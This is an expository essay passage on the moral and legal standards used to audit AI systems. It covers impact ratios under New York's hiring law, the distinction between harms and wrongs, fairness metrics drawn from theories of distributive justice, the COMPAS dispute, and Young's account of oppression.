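# Justice, Fundamental Rights and Oppression as Standards for Auditing AI Systems

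## What an audit judges, and why it needs a standard of wrong

AI auditing means examining an AI system from outside the team that built it, to hold its makers or users to account. Regulators, journalists, academics, law firms, consultancies and campaign groups all do it. They have examined hiring software, face recognition, search engines, and the tools that courts and hospitals use to rank people by risk or need. An audit produces evidence about how a system behaves, such as how often it makes mistakes and about whom. To call that behaviour a failure, an auditor also needs a standard, meaning a moral, political or legal principle about how the system ought to treat people. Accountability researchers take their standards mostly from theories of distributive justice, accounts of structural injustice and oppression, and the law of fundamental rights.

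In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against "articulated expectations", with accountability as its explicit or implicit aim. Independence rules out a check by the engineers who built the system, though a separate team inside the same company can qualify. The target has to be a specific system, ideally one in real use, so a paper on the fairness of a hypothetical model is not an audit. Someone also has to state what they expected of the system, or the auditor has nothing to compare the measurements with.

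The definition leaves open where those expectations come from. Birhane and colleagues treat choosing them as a separate stage, "standards identification", which comes before any testing. The resulting standard can be as loose as a list of AI principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule, a guideline in US employment law under which a selection rate below 80 percent of the rate for the most selected group counts as evidence of discrimination.

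Companies can hire auditors before there is a standard to audit against. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each hire an external auditor of model safety by 31 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies' minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. An auditor who starts on time could therefore work for a month without an agreed minimum to check those controls against. The pledges are also voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

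### From housing tests to impact ratios

Older audits had less trouble settling on a standard of wrong, because their design nearly contained one. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces auditing to American research on racial discrimination. In the 1940s and 1950s, before civil rights statutes existed, civic groups worked with researchers to document discrimination and used the results to persuade people to change. Residents often ran the surveys themselves. The organisers valued participation itself, because people trusted findings they had gathered themselves and were readier to act on them. In the 1970s the federal housing department paid for large tests in which people went through the actual process of looking for a home. The tests documented discrimination against Black tenants and buyers across the country and influenced federal policy.

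Researchers later moved to correspondence studies, in which they send employers invented résumés that differ only in a signal of race or gender. Partnerships with community groups had cost a lot and done little for academic careers, and journals had come to expect tighter statistics. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent four résumés in response to each of more than 1,300 job advertisements, and the invented Black applicants got markedly fewer calls. A few researchers could now do what had once taken a crowd of volunteers, but the studies no longer included the volunteers' stories. Many newer studies also send each employer only one version of the résumé, so they can estimate a rate of discrimination for a whole labour market but cannot identify which employers discriminate. Two critics in the field called this result "villainy without villains". Audits of algorithms partly avoid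 this problem because they usually examine one named system.

When two applicants with matched résumés differ only in race and the employer calls one of them, race must have influenced the decision. US law calls this disparate treatment, and anyone who thinks race should not count in hiring can conclude from the data that the employer did wrong. (Some scholars object that race is not a detachable label, and that holding everything else constant removes much of what being Black in America involves.) Many high-stakes algorithms, however, take no race or gender as an input, so most auditors of algorithms measure disparate impact, the difference in outcomes between groups under a rule that looks neutral. Such a difference is more open to argument than the résumé result, because it may reflect a difference in qualifications, and somebody must then decide whether it is fair to require the qualification.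 Other auditors compare accuracy between groups. Vecchione and colleagues observe that this comparison rests on the belief that everyone is entitled to an equally accurate assessment, even if not to the same outcome. That belief may well be right, but it does not come from measurement.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a yearly bias audit, but it sets no standard for judging the result. Under the final rule from the city's consumer and worker protection department, DCWP (2023), the auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the selection rate for each race and sex category by the rate of the most selected category. If a tool advances 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, the rates are 50 and 30 percent, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6, well under four-fifths. The employer must publish that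 figure but may keep using the tool. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance, states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Anti-discrimination law determines whether 0.6 is unlawful, and another agency handles complaints about discrimination.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a paper on audits of software for analysing DNA evidence, cites the New York law as an example of how an audit can meet every requirement and still assess bias incompletely. The concern is "audit washing", in which a poor audit lends credibility to a poor system. In December 2025 the State Comptroller judged the law's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Stricter enforcement would lead to more published ratios, but Local Law 144 would still have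 no rule for interpreting them.

### Harms and wrongs

Auditors tend to describe what they are looking for as harm. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of public algorithms and counted a behaviour as problematic if it causes or might cause harm. Its examples of harm come from a professional code of ethics and include "unjustified physical or mental injury" and "unjustified damage to property". Calling an injury or damage unjustified takes a judgment as well as an observation, and the review gives no test for making that judgment.

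*Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) draws on the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg to distinguish harms from wrongs. On this account, a harm is a setback to a person's interests that leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A wrong is unjust treatment, which the person has a valid claim against. Someone who attacks a stranger and gets hurt when the stranger fights back is harmed but not wronged. An earthquake also harms people without wronging them, though they may have a claim against a builder who ignored the building code.

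With AI systems, harm and wrong can each occur without the other. Suppose a company uses an automated system to choose whom to lay off, and the system picks an employee on good grounds. Losing her income is a serious harm, but the company has not wronged her. In another case, Company A's algorithm rejects a job seeker because he belongs to a protected group. He is no worse off, because he has meanwhile accepted a job at Company B and disliked Company A so much that he would have turned it down anyway. Company A has still wronged him, because he had a claim to an assessment free of discrimination.

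Harm and wrong coincide in a well-known case. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues audited an algorithm that a large hospital system used to assign extra care. The algorithm treated the cost of a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was, which biased it against Black patients, who unjustly lost care as a result. Diberardino and colleagues go further and hold that the white patients who gained from the error were also wronged, since they too received unjust treatment within the system. That is harder to accept, because it is unclear what claim a patient has against getting too much help. More data about the hospital would not settle this disagreement.

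The distinction can decide who can sue. The credit bureau TransUnion sold a product that flagged a person's credit file as a "potential match" if the name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others under restrictions (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2021). A class action over these alerts covered 8,185 people. An auditor counting misleading alerts would have counted them all alike, but the U.S. Supreme Court divided them into two groups. It found that 1,853 people had suffered concrete harm because TransUnion had sent misleading reports on them to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not sue over the company's careless procedures because their alerts were in internal files that no business had received in the period at issue.

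Some writers combine harm and wrong into one idea. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), a study of harms from forecasting, provisionally defines harm as "unjustly or wrongly setting back an interest" and leaves the meaning of "unjust" to later research. This usage has some basis in Feinberg's own writing. He allowed that a plague does enormous harm in the ordinary sense, but reserved harm in "the usual legal sense" for cases where a person has invaded the interest. An audit that used the combined definition would miss both the laid-off employee, who may need help, and the rejected job seeker, who has the stronger complaint. Diberardino and colleagues add that talking only about harm can understate what companies owe, because suffering a harm does not by itself oblige anybody to remedy it.

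Measurement can establish a harm, given some agreement about which interests count and what would have happened otherwise. Both can be hard to settle. People get used to bad conditions and stop reporting them as setbacks, and if a system injures someone but spares them a worse injury, a strict comparison shows no harm. Better evidence and a more careful choice of baseline can reduce these problems, but they can't determine whether someone was wronged. Two auditors can agree on every figure about the layoffs and still disagree about whether the company had good grounds for them, because they apply different standards.

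### Kinds of harm

Researchers who classify the harms of AI usually begin with two kinds. An allocative harm is the loss of a resource or an opportunity, such as a loan, a flat or a place on a shortlist. A representational harm is a portrayal that demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out. One system can cause both. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) gives the example of an image classifier that mislabels female computer scientists as teachers. The labels reinforce a stereotype about who does technical work, and if a university relies on them to find candidates, women also lose the chance of a job.

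Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, extended the pair to five types after reviewing 172 articles and frameworks.

| Type of harm | What it covers | An example from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping, demeaning or erasing a group | Searches for Black-sounding names bring up more advertisements that mention arrest |
| Allocative | Loss of opportunities or money | Advertisers target housing ads by race, so some people see fewer homes |
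| Quality of service | Worse performance for some groups | Speech recognition has a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | Loss of privacy, control, safety or well-being | A controlling ex-partner connects to a woman's car through its app |
| Societal | Damage to public information, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Bots spread propaganda and give an illusion of mass agreement |

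The categories overlap, and the reviewers found more than one type of harm in about 80 percent of the articles. The taxonomy is a useful checklist, especially for harms that an auditor would never find in a spreadsheet of hiring decisions. But it cannot replace a standard of wrong, because it presupposes one. Shelby and colleagues describe allocative harms as "inequitable" distribution and representational harms as "unjust" hierarchies. To apply those labels, an auditor must already know which distributions are inequitable and which hierarchies are unjust.

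In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) tried to define representational harm precisely enough to measure it. They separate what an output does, such as stereotyping gay men as unmasculine, from its effects in the world. They define the harm as an effect, the entrenchment of a "harmful social hierarchy", which is an ordering of people that distributes power and opportunity unequally. Their work makes the concept clearer by giving annotators a detailed list of patterns to check an output against. They hold that a hierarchy of race or gender is harmful, while a ranking of sports teams usually is not, because in "a just world" race and gender would have no bearing on who gets power and resources. Most people would agree, but this is still a claim about justice, and the measurements depend on it.

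### Three families of standards

People can also agree that an act is wrong and disagree about why, which matters because the reason determines what else an auditor should look for. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, discusses a man who makes a pornographic deepfake of a woman with technology that guarantees nobody else will ever learn of it. By stipulation, she suffers no setback. The philosopher Carl Öhman, who devised the case, thinks the act is wrong because such pornography plays a part in a wider system that degrades women. Kirkpatrick replies that a rich, white, heterosexual man in her place would have a complaint too. Kirkpatrick holds that the wrong lies in taking away a person's authority over their own likeness, and that oppression explains why the wrong is often so grave. Kirkpatrick concedes that some readers will see no wrong in the private case, and has no argument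 that would compel them to. An auditor who followed Öhman would study whom deepfake tools target and how that affects women's standing, while one who followed Kirkpatrick would check for consent, whoever the subject was.

The standards in use fall into three broad families, and the hiring tool with the impact ratio of 0.6 can serve to introduce them.

An auditor who works from distributive justice treats interviews as a scarce good and asks whether the tool gives men and women the shares they should receive. Computer scientists have turned theories of distributive justice into fairness metrics, such as the impact ratio, that compare a system's decisions or errors across groups.

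Auditors who start from structural injustice examine which social relations the system sustains. Many of them draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who understood oppression as institutional processes that keep a group from developing and expressing its abilities. Even if the ratio rose to 1.0, they would still ask who wrote the job criteria, what work the rejected women end up doing, and whether applicants had any say in the process.

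Fundamental rights lawyers start with a person who holds a claim, and ask whose rights the system limits and how that limit is justified. European courts test the justification for proportionality by asking whether the measure suits a legitimate aim, whether a less restrictive one would achieve it, and whether the burden on the person is excessive. A rejected applicant may therefore have a good case even when the ratio is 1.0, and an employer may have a good defence when it is 0.6.

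## Distributive justice turned into fairness metrics

An auditor who reports an impact ratio of 0.6 between women's and men's interview rates has already made four moral choices. The auditor has treated an interview as the benefit to count, chosen men and women as the groups to compare, set aside any difference in their qualifications, and assumed that their shares should be equal or close to it. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) showed in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* that the standard fairness metrics for yes-or-no decisions all follow from these four kinds of choices. The choices usually go unstated when the metrics are used, and the paper's framework requires people to state them.

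### From a benefit to a number

The chain starts with what the system distributes. A bank's tool grants or refuses loans, but a loan helps someone who can repay it and may ruin someone who can't. Baumann and colleagues therefore assign a value, or utility, to each combination of the decision and whether the person would repay.

Philosophers have argued for decades about what a society should equalise. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Binns, 2017) lists welfare, resources such as income, capabilities (what people are actually able to do), and equal political status. An insurance price mostly affects resources, while a ban from an online discussion has more to do with welfare or capabilities. Most fairness metrics leave this question out and score a favourable decision as 1 and an unfavourable one as 0 for everybody.

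Next the auditor chooses the groups. Baumann and colleagues limit these to socially salient ones, such as race or gender, where membership plausibly has some causal influence on the prediction or the outcome. The auditor then decides what could justify unequal shares, usually need, merit or desert. The chosen feature is the "claim differentiator", and people who are alike on it have equal claims. It might be the ability to repay for loans, or how ill somebody is for hospital care.

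The pattern, which comes last, is the rule for how the benefit should be distributed among people with equal claims. The auditor calculates E(U | J = j, A = a), the average utility U of the people in group a who have claim j, and compares the groups' averages using the chosen pattern. Suppose a loan counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. If everybody has the same claim, the average is the group's approval rate, and equality means equal approval rates. If only people who would repay have a claim, the auditor compares approval rates only among those people. The only difference between the two measures is the view of who deserves a loan.

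### Rival patterns

Egalitarians favour equality of some sort. They disagree about whether people should get the same things or relate to one another as equals (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Egalitarianism*, 2002). The simplest pattern is strict equality, in which everyone with the same claim gets the same amount.

John Rawls, the American philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971), proposed two principles. One gives everyone the same basic rights and liberties. The other, as worded in his essay *Justice As Fairness*, permits social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all "under conditions of fair equality of opportunity" and are "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society".

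Fair equality of opportunity requires more than open competition. People with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects whatever their family background, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* includes educational opportunity in the principle for that reason. The condition about the least advantaged is called the difference principle. Rawls put fair opportunity ahead of it, so a society may not improve the position of its poorest members by closing jobs and offices to some of them. Computer scientists use a general version of the difference principle called maximin, which selects the option that leaves the worst-off group as well off as possible.

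Luck egalitarians object to inequality from brute luck but accept inequality from choice. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) uses four job applicants to show how this view can differ from Rawls's. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. If years of education measure effort, a Rawlsian gives Alice and Bob the same prospects. A luck egalitarian who follows the economist John Roemer ranks each applicant only against others of the same gender, on the ground that nobody is to blame for how much schooling their gender tends to get. Alice ranks top among the women and Ben among the men, so they should have the same prospects, and Bob may end up with a worse job than Alice.

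Making compensation depend on choice can also be harsh. Binns cites Elizabeth Anderson's objection that luck egalitarians would not compensate people who give up paid work to care for dependents, because they chose to do so.

Prioritarians want to maximise total benefit but give extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Sufficientarians care about whether each person has enough and see no value in equality beyond that point. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, give the example that makes sufficiency most persuasive. Ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, and there are forty units. If everyone gets four units, all ten die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

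The patterns rank even simple options differently. Suppose a city can run a public service in three ways and scores how well off two equally sized groups would be under each. The scores are (60, 60), (80, 65) and (100, 58).

| Pattern | (60, 60) or (80, 65)? | (60, 60) or (100, 58)? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | (60, 60) | (60, 60) |
| Difference principle, applied to groups | (80, 65), because 65 is more than 60 | (60, 60), because 60 is more than 58 |
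| Priority, with the worse-off group counting double | (80, 65), by 210 to 180 | (100, 58), by 216 to 180 |
| Sufficiency, with a minimum of 59 | No preference, since both reach it | (60, 60), because 58 falls short |

A luck egalitarian could not fill in a row at all without knowing how the groups came to differ.

Moving from (80, 65) to (60, 60) takes 20 points from one group and 5 from the other, and nobody gains. This is the levelling-down objection to strict equality, and it has persuaded many philosophers to prefer the difference principle or priority. Some egalitarians accept the result. Hertweck and colleagues note that G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin defend equality as an account of what justice is before anyone weighs it against other values. On that view, (60, 60) is more just, but a city could still have good reason to choose (80, 65).

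### The metrics, with numbers

Nearly all the metrics in common use follow the pattern of equality, but they differ in who is entitled to equal treatment. The formulas below describe a tool that flags benefit claims for investigation. D = 1 means the tool flags a claim, Y = 1 means the claim is actually wrongful, and A is the claimant's group. The vertical bar means "among".

- Demographic parity, also called statistical parity: P(D = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a. The tool flags the same share of each group.
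- Equal true positive rates: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is the same for every group a. The tool catches the same share of each group's wrongful claims.
- Equal false positive rates: P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) is the same for every group a. The tool flags the same share of each group's rightful claims.
- Equal precision, also called predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) is the same for every group a. A flag is equally likely to be correct in each group.

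A tool satisfies "equalised odds" if its true and false positive rates are the same across groups. Computer scientists call equal true positive rates alone "equality of opportunity", which is confusing because the metric covers far less than Rawls meant by the phrase.

Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 claimants. A has 100 wrongful claims and B has 200. In both groups, the tool flags 70 percent of the wrongful claims and 10 percent of the rightful ones.

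| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful claims | 100 | 200 |
| Rightful claims | 900 | 800 |
| Wrongful claims flagged (70%) | 70 | 140 |
| Rightful claims flagged (10%) | 90 | 80 |
| All claims flagged | 160 | 220 |
| Precision | 70/160, about 44% | 140/220, about 64% |

The tool passes equalised odds exactly but fails demographic parity and equal precision. It flags 16 percent of A and 22 percent of B, so under demographic parity B appears to be the victim, because its members face more investigations. Under equal precision the victim appears to be A, since most of the people flagged in that group have done nothing wrong. An auditor who reports only one of these measures has in effect decided which group has the grievance.

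### Why the tests conflict

Better engineering will not usually remove the conflict, as a few lines of algebra show. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its claims that are wrongful, and N its size. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the precision.

The tool correctly flags TPR × p × N claims and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × N. Among all flagged claims, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting these equal gives

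FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For group A this is 0.1/0.9 × 0.5625/0.4375 × 0.7 = 0.10, as expected. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, only the term p/(1 − p) differs on the right-hand side, so their false positive rates must differ.

To raise the benefits tool's precision for A to B's 64 percent while still catching 70 wrongful claims, the office would have to cut the wrong flags in A from 90 to 40. That would take a more accurate tool for A, and honest claimants in B would then be more than twice as likely to face an investigation as honest claimants in A (10 percent against 4.4 percent). The office could more easily lower B's precision to 44 percent by flagging another 100 honest people in B. This would again be levelling down, because it would equalise precision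 without making anyone better off.

### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became famous in 2016 in an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts to score a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida. The county used the tool mainly to decide whether to release or detain people before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters matched the scores to court and jail records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score above 4 as higher risk. Their comparison of errors covered 7,214 people.

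| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored higher risk among those not rearrested (false positives) | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| Scored low risk among those rearrested (false negatives) | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Rearrested among those scored higher risk (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied that auditors should check precision, and that COMPAS passed that test. Other critics of ProPublica checked calibration, which requires each score to correspond to the same chance of reoffending in both groups, and found that COMPAS passed this too. Precision was close to equal in ProPublica's own figures, so the two sides barely disagreed about how the tool performed.

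In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used a version of the formula above to explain how both could be right. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Because these base rates differed, any cutoff at which COMPAS was equally precise for both groups had to produce unequal false positive or false negative rates. Some critics had objected that ProPublica's cutoff of 4 was too low, but Chouldechova also found a significant imbalance at 7.

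The algebra accounts for only part of the gap in false positives. In ProPublica's counts, p/(1 − p) is about 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If precision and true positive rates had been identical for both groups, the Black false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times the white one. It was 1.9 times as high, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were later rearrested than of the white defendants who were. A different cutoff or tool could have shifted some of the imbalance between false positives and false negatives, but no tool with equal precision could have removed it.

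Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a broader result about scores that work as probabilities. They set three conditions. The scores should be calibrated within each group. The average score should be the same in both groups among people who turn out to have the predicted property, such as reoffending, and also among people who turn out not to have it. A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so replacing the software with a panel of judges would not remove the conflict.

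*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year dataset, which inflated the overall reoffending rate to 45.1 percent, when the corrected rate is 36.2 percent. The mistake considerably changed precision, the other side's measure, but barely changed the error rates that ProPublica relied on. Those error rates are therefore more reliable than the precision figures in the same tables.

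How much the gap matters depends on how courts use the scores. Chouldechova analysed a hypothetical rule under which everyone labelled high risk receives the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. The difference in average penalty between two groups is then the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the difference in the groups' high-risk rates. If the maximum is 12 months longer than the minimum, ProPublica's false positive rates imply that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants (0.214 × 12). Some courts use risk scores to offer help, so a high score may benefit the defendant. The same gap would then favour Black defendants, which is why the chain has to begin with utility.

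### What each side had to assume

ProPublica's comparison assumes that people who go on to behave alike have equal claims, so two defendants who would not reoffend deserve the same chance of a low score, whatever their race. Northpointe's comparison starts from what a court knows when it makes its decision. A judge can't know who will reoffend, so people with the same score should present the same risk. Kleinberg and colleagues add a practical reason for this requirement. If a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one race than for another, judges would have an incentive to interpret it differently depending on race.

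Heidari and colleagues put the disagreement in terms of responsibility. They show that equalised odds is a case of Rawlsian equality of opportunity if people with the same true outcome are equally accountable for it, and that equal precision is a case of luck egalitarian opportunity if people with the same prediction are equally accountable for their predicted risk. In their view, the impossibility results describe a clash between moral assumptions. They argue that usually at most one of these is acceptable in a given setting, so there is often no reason to want both metrics.

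The law sometimes does something close to holding people accountable for a prediction. Heidari and colleagues give the example of drunk driving, where the law punishes everyone who takes the risk, even though luck decides which drivers crash. COMPAS fits this example poorly because a drunk driver chose to drink, whereas the COMPAS score drew on things like crime in a defendant's family, social circle and neighbourhood. Binns argues that a luck egalitarian should object to those inputs because people mostly do not choose them, and that even a person who did choose to stay in a high-crime area might have done so to help the community. The luck egalitarian argument for equal precision also requires the true outcome to represent how well things go for the person. It does for a student who passes an exam, but what matters for a defendant is being released, which the score is supposed to influence.

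ProPublica's premise also has a weak point. Its data treats a new arrest as the "true outcome", but arrests also depend on where the police look. Heidari and colleagues warn that such labels may reflect past injustice. Binns asks why the base rates differ at all, citing the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who argues that statistical facts about crime partly result from what the white majority does or fails to do. The history of these base rates makes it harder to treat 51 and 39 percent as neutral inputs, though it does not determine which metric an auditor should use.

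The right premise may also vary with the setting. Binns borrows Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice", in which different goods follow different rules. Equal opportunity may be enough for jobs, while votes should go to everyone regardless of talent. Airport security checks might call for demographic parity even if base rates differ, because searching some groups much more than others could harm social solidarity. Chouldechova finds demographic parity hard to justify for predicting reoffending. The impossibility theorems therefore seem best read as requiring auditors to choose between metrics, for reasons that have to come from the setting.

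### When equality makes people worse off

Equal precision in the benefits office was one way of levelling down. Baumann and colleagues describe another, in medicine, where a metric meant to help a group harms it. A hospital has a new cancer drug and measures outcomes by how much healthy life a patient loses over the next year. Patients who tolerate the drug are cured and lose nothing, those who get side effects lose 0.8 of a year, and untreated patients lose 0.4. A patient with a probability q of tolerating the drug therefore expects to lose 0.8 × (1 − q) if treated, which is less than 0.4 only when q is above one half. The hospital treats patients above that threshold.

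Clinical trials mostly recruited people from outside a minority group, so patients in that group get side effects more often. Fewer of them receive the drug as a result. An auditor might see the low treatment rate and demand demographic parity. To comply, the hospital could treat a minority patient with a 30 percent chance of tolerating the drug, which would raise that patient's expected loss from 0.4 to 0.56. It could also refuse a majority patient with a 70 percent chance, which would raise that patient's expected loss from 0.24 to 0.4. Both changes would bring the treatment rates closer together, but each would leave the patient worse off. A hospital that followed maximin with the real utilities would avoid this. No allocation rule can resolve the complaint that the researchers should have recruited minority patients for the trials.

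Heidari and colleagues tested a similar idea on data about 1,994 American communities. They trained a model to predict violent crime and compared two ways of making it fair. One reduced the differences in prediction error between mostly white and mostly non-white neighbourhoods. The other maximised the average utility of whichever group was worse off. The first method quickly brought the gaps in error to about zero, but left the disadvantaged group with much lower utility. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that they made up the utility functions, so the experiment shows that this harm can happen, but not how often.

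One alternative is to set a floor that every group must reach. Hertweck and colleagues discuss one such proposal, "levelling up" by Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell, which requires a minimum selection rate, precision or true positive rate. Making the better-off group worse off does not help meet a floor, but someone has to justify the number chosen. If the floor is 90 percent and one group gets 90 while another gets 100, a sufficientarian is satisfied, but an egalitarian may still suspect bias.

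### How well the mapping fits the philosophy

Theories of distributive justice mostly concern individuals, whereas the metrics compare group averages, which can hide the individual outcomes that these theories address. Suppose 50 points is enough to live on. In one group, 95 people have 51 points and five have nothing, so the average is 48.45. In another group, 95 people have 49 points and five have 100, so the average is 51.55. An auditor who checked whether each group's average reached 50 would pass the second group, in which almost everyone has too little. Hertweck and colleagues, whose argument this example follows, recommend comparing the share of each group that has enough. Maximin has the same weakness when auditors apply it to groups, since the poorest people may belong to a group that does well on average.

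Hertweck and colleagues conclude that researchers have misdescribed what the metrics do. Every real system departs from whatever distribution would be ideal, and a group metric can test whether those departures fall more heavily on some groups. If all students deserve a B and a teacher gives one to everyone except the members of one small group, who get a C, the grades are nearly equal overall, but comparing group averages exposes the bias. If a bank clerk decides each loan by tossing a coin, approval rates are about equal across groups, but many deserving applicants get nothing. A system can therefore pass a fairness metric and fail the theory of justice usually attached to it, or the other way round, so auditors need to measure both. This account of the metrics is more modest and more accurate than those in the earlier papers. It is also self-criticism, since Michele Loi co-authored all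 three attempts at the mapping.

Another problem is that Rawls was writing about the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution and main economic and social arrangements, as *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. According to *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)*, his principles apply to that structure as a whole. A bank that gives fewer loans to poor applicants does not by itself breach the difference principle, because taxes, schools and public housing may more than make up for it. Nor does a bank satisfy the principle just by maximising the average score of its worst-off group of applicants, because its applicants may include very few of society's least advantaged people.

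In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that the basic structure consists of social and technical systems, that AI increasingly shapes how they work, and that principles of justice therefore apply to AI used within them. He says such AI should be publicly justifiable, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off. The argument is convincing for courts, welfare offices and perhaps credit scoring, which affect people's whole lives and are hard to avoid. It is weaker for one company's hiring tool, unless so many employers buy the same product that a rejection by one amounts to a rejection by most. Even where Gabriel is right, the difference principle concerns the combined effect of many institutions. An auditor can report that a tool makes the least advantaged worse off, which is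 relevant evidence, but can't conclude from one system's results that the principle has been violated.

Fair equality of opportunity seems easier to apply to a single decision, but the usual metric, equalised odds, leaves out much of it. Equalised odds compares people who have the same true outcome, such as being good at a job. Rawls also wanted people of equal talent to have an equal chance to become good at it. A hiring tool can satisfy equalised odds among the engineers who apply even if girls with a gift for engineering rarely get to study it. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their Rawlsian formula works only if a person's "effort" does not depend on circumstances, but their own example of effort, years of education, plainly does.

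Recent work has mostly improved the measurements without changing the theories. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) restates the framework of Baumann and colleagues and uses two case studies to show the moral choices behind group metrics. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* adds that people judge procedures as well as shares. Its example is an automatic speeding fine that treats every driver identically, including one rushing to see a sick relative in hospital. Comparing group averages would not reveal what might be unfair about such a fine.

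Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to metrics that compare a single number with a fixed threshold. In a small group, one decision can change the result. If the most successful group has a selection rate of 80 percent, a group of ten passes the four-fifths rule when seven of its members are selected (a ratio of 0.875) and fails when six are (0.75). Ferrara proposes statistical tests adapted to the size of each group. These tests identify cases where there is too little data to find a disparity, which is especially useful for small subgroups.

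Ferrara also developed a check for bias hidden by equal outcomes. A model might favour a group because of one feature and penalise it because of another, so that the effects cancel out and the approval rates match. The check calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second program to guess people's group from those contributions alone. If the guesses are more accurate than chance, the model handles the groups differently, even when demographic parity holds exactly.

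## Structural injustice and the five forms of oppression

Fairness metrics compare how a system treats the people who reach it, but leave out why those people need it and what happens to them afterwards. *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) illustrates what this can miss with the invented case of Mandy, a low-paid single mother. A technology company has expanded in her city, its well-paid staff are buying up homes, and rents are rising. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more. She applies for a bank loan and gets the maximum amount, because the company has built equality of opportunity into the lending algorithm. She still cannot afford to live in the city and will probably sink into debt.

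This algorithm would pass an audit that compared approval rates, but Kasirzadeh argues that passing has little moral significance while the company keeps driving up rents. A follower of Rawls could agree, because Rawls's principles cover housing and wages as well as loans. Mandy's case is therefore mainly an argument against judging one allocation in isolation, which Kasirzadeh calls "local" distributive justice. Iris Marion Young, whose work Kasirzadeh draws on, had a deeper objection.

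### Young's objection to distribution

*Five Faces of Oppression* (Young, 2014), an essay from around 1990, argues that justice also covers the institutional conditions people need to develop their abilities, communicate and cooperate. Those conditions include a fair distribution of goods, but also decision-making procedures, the division of labour and culture, which Young thought did not fit the logic of distribution. For example, an auditor can count how many women a hiring tool shortlists. But if the firm looks down on the jobs that women mostly do, the problem is how people regard one another, which is not something that can be redistributed.

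Young held that injustice takes two main forms, oppression and domination. *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination* (Naudts, 2024) sets out both definitions. Oppression consists of institutional processes that keep some people from learning and using satisfying skills in settings where others recognise them, or from expressing their view of social life where others can listen. Domination keeps people from helping to decide the conditions under which they act. People are dominated whenever somebody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never uses it.

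Oppression traditionally meant tyranny, as under apartheid in South Africa. Young followed the social movements of the 1960s and 1970s in also applying the word to "the everyday practices of a well-intentioned liberal society". In this wider sense, a group can be oppressed without having an oppressor, although Young thought some other group is always privileged in relation to it.

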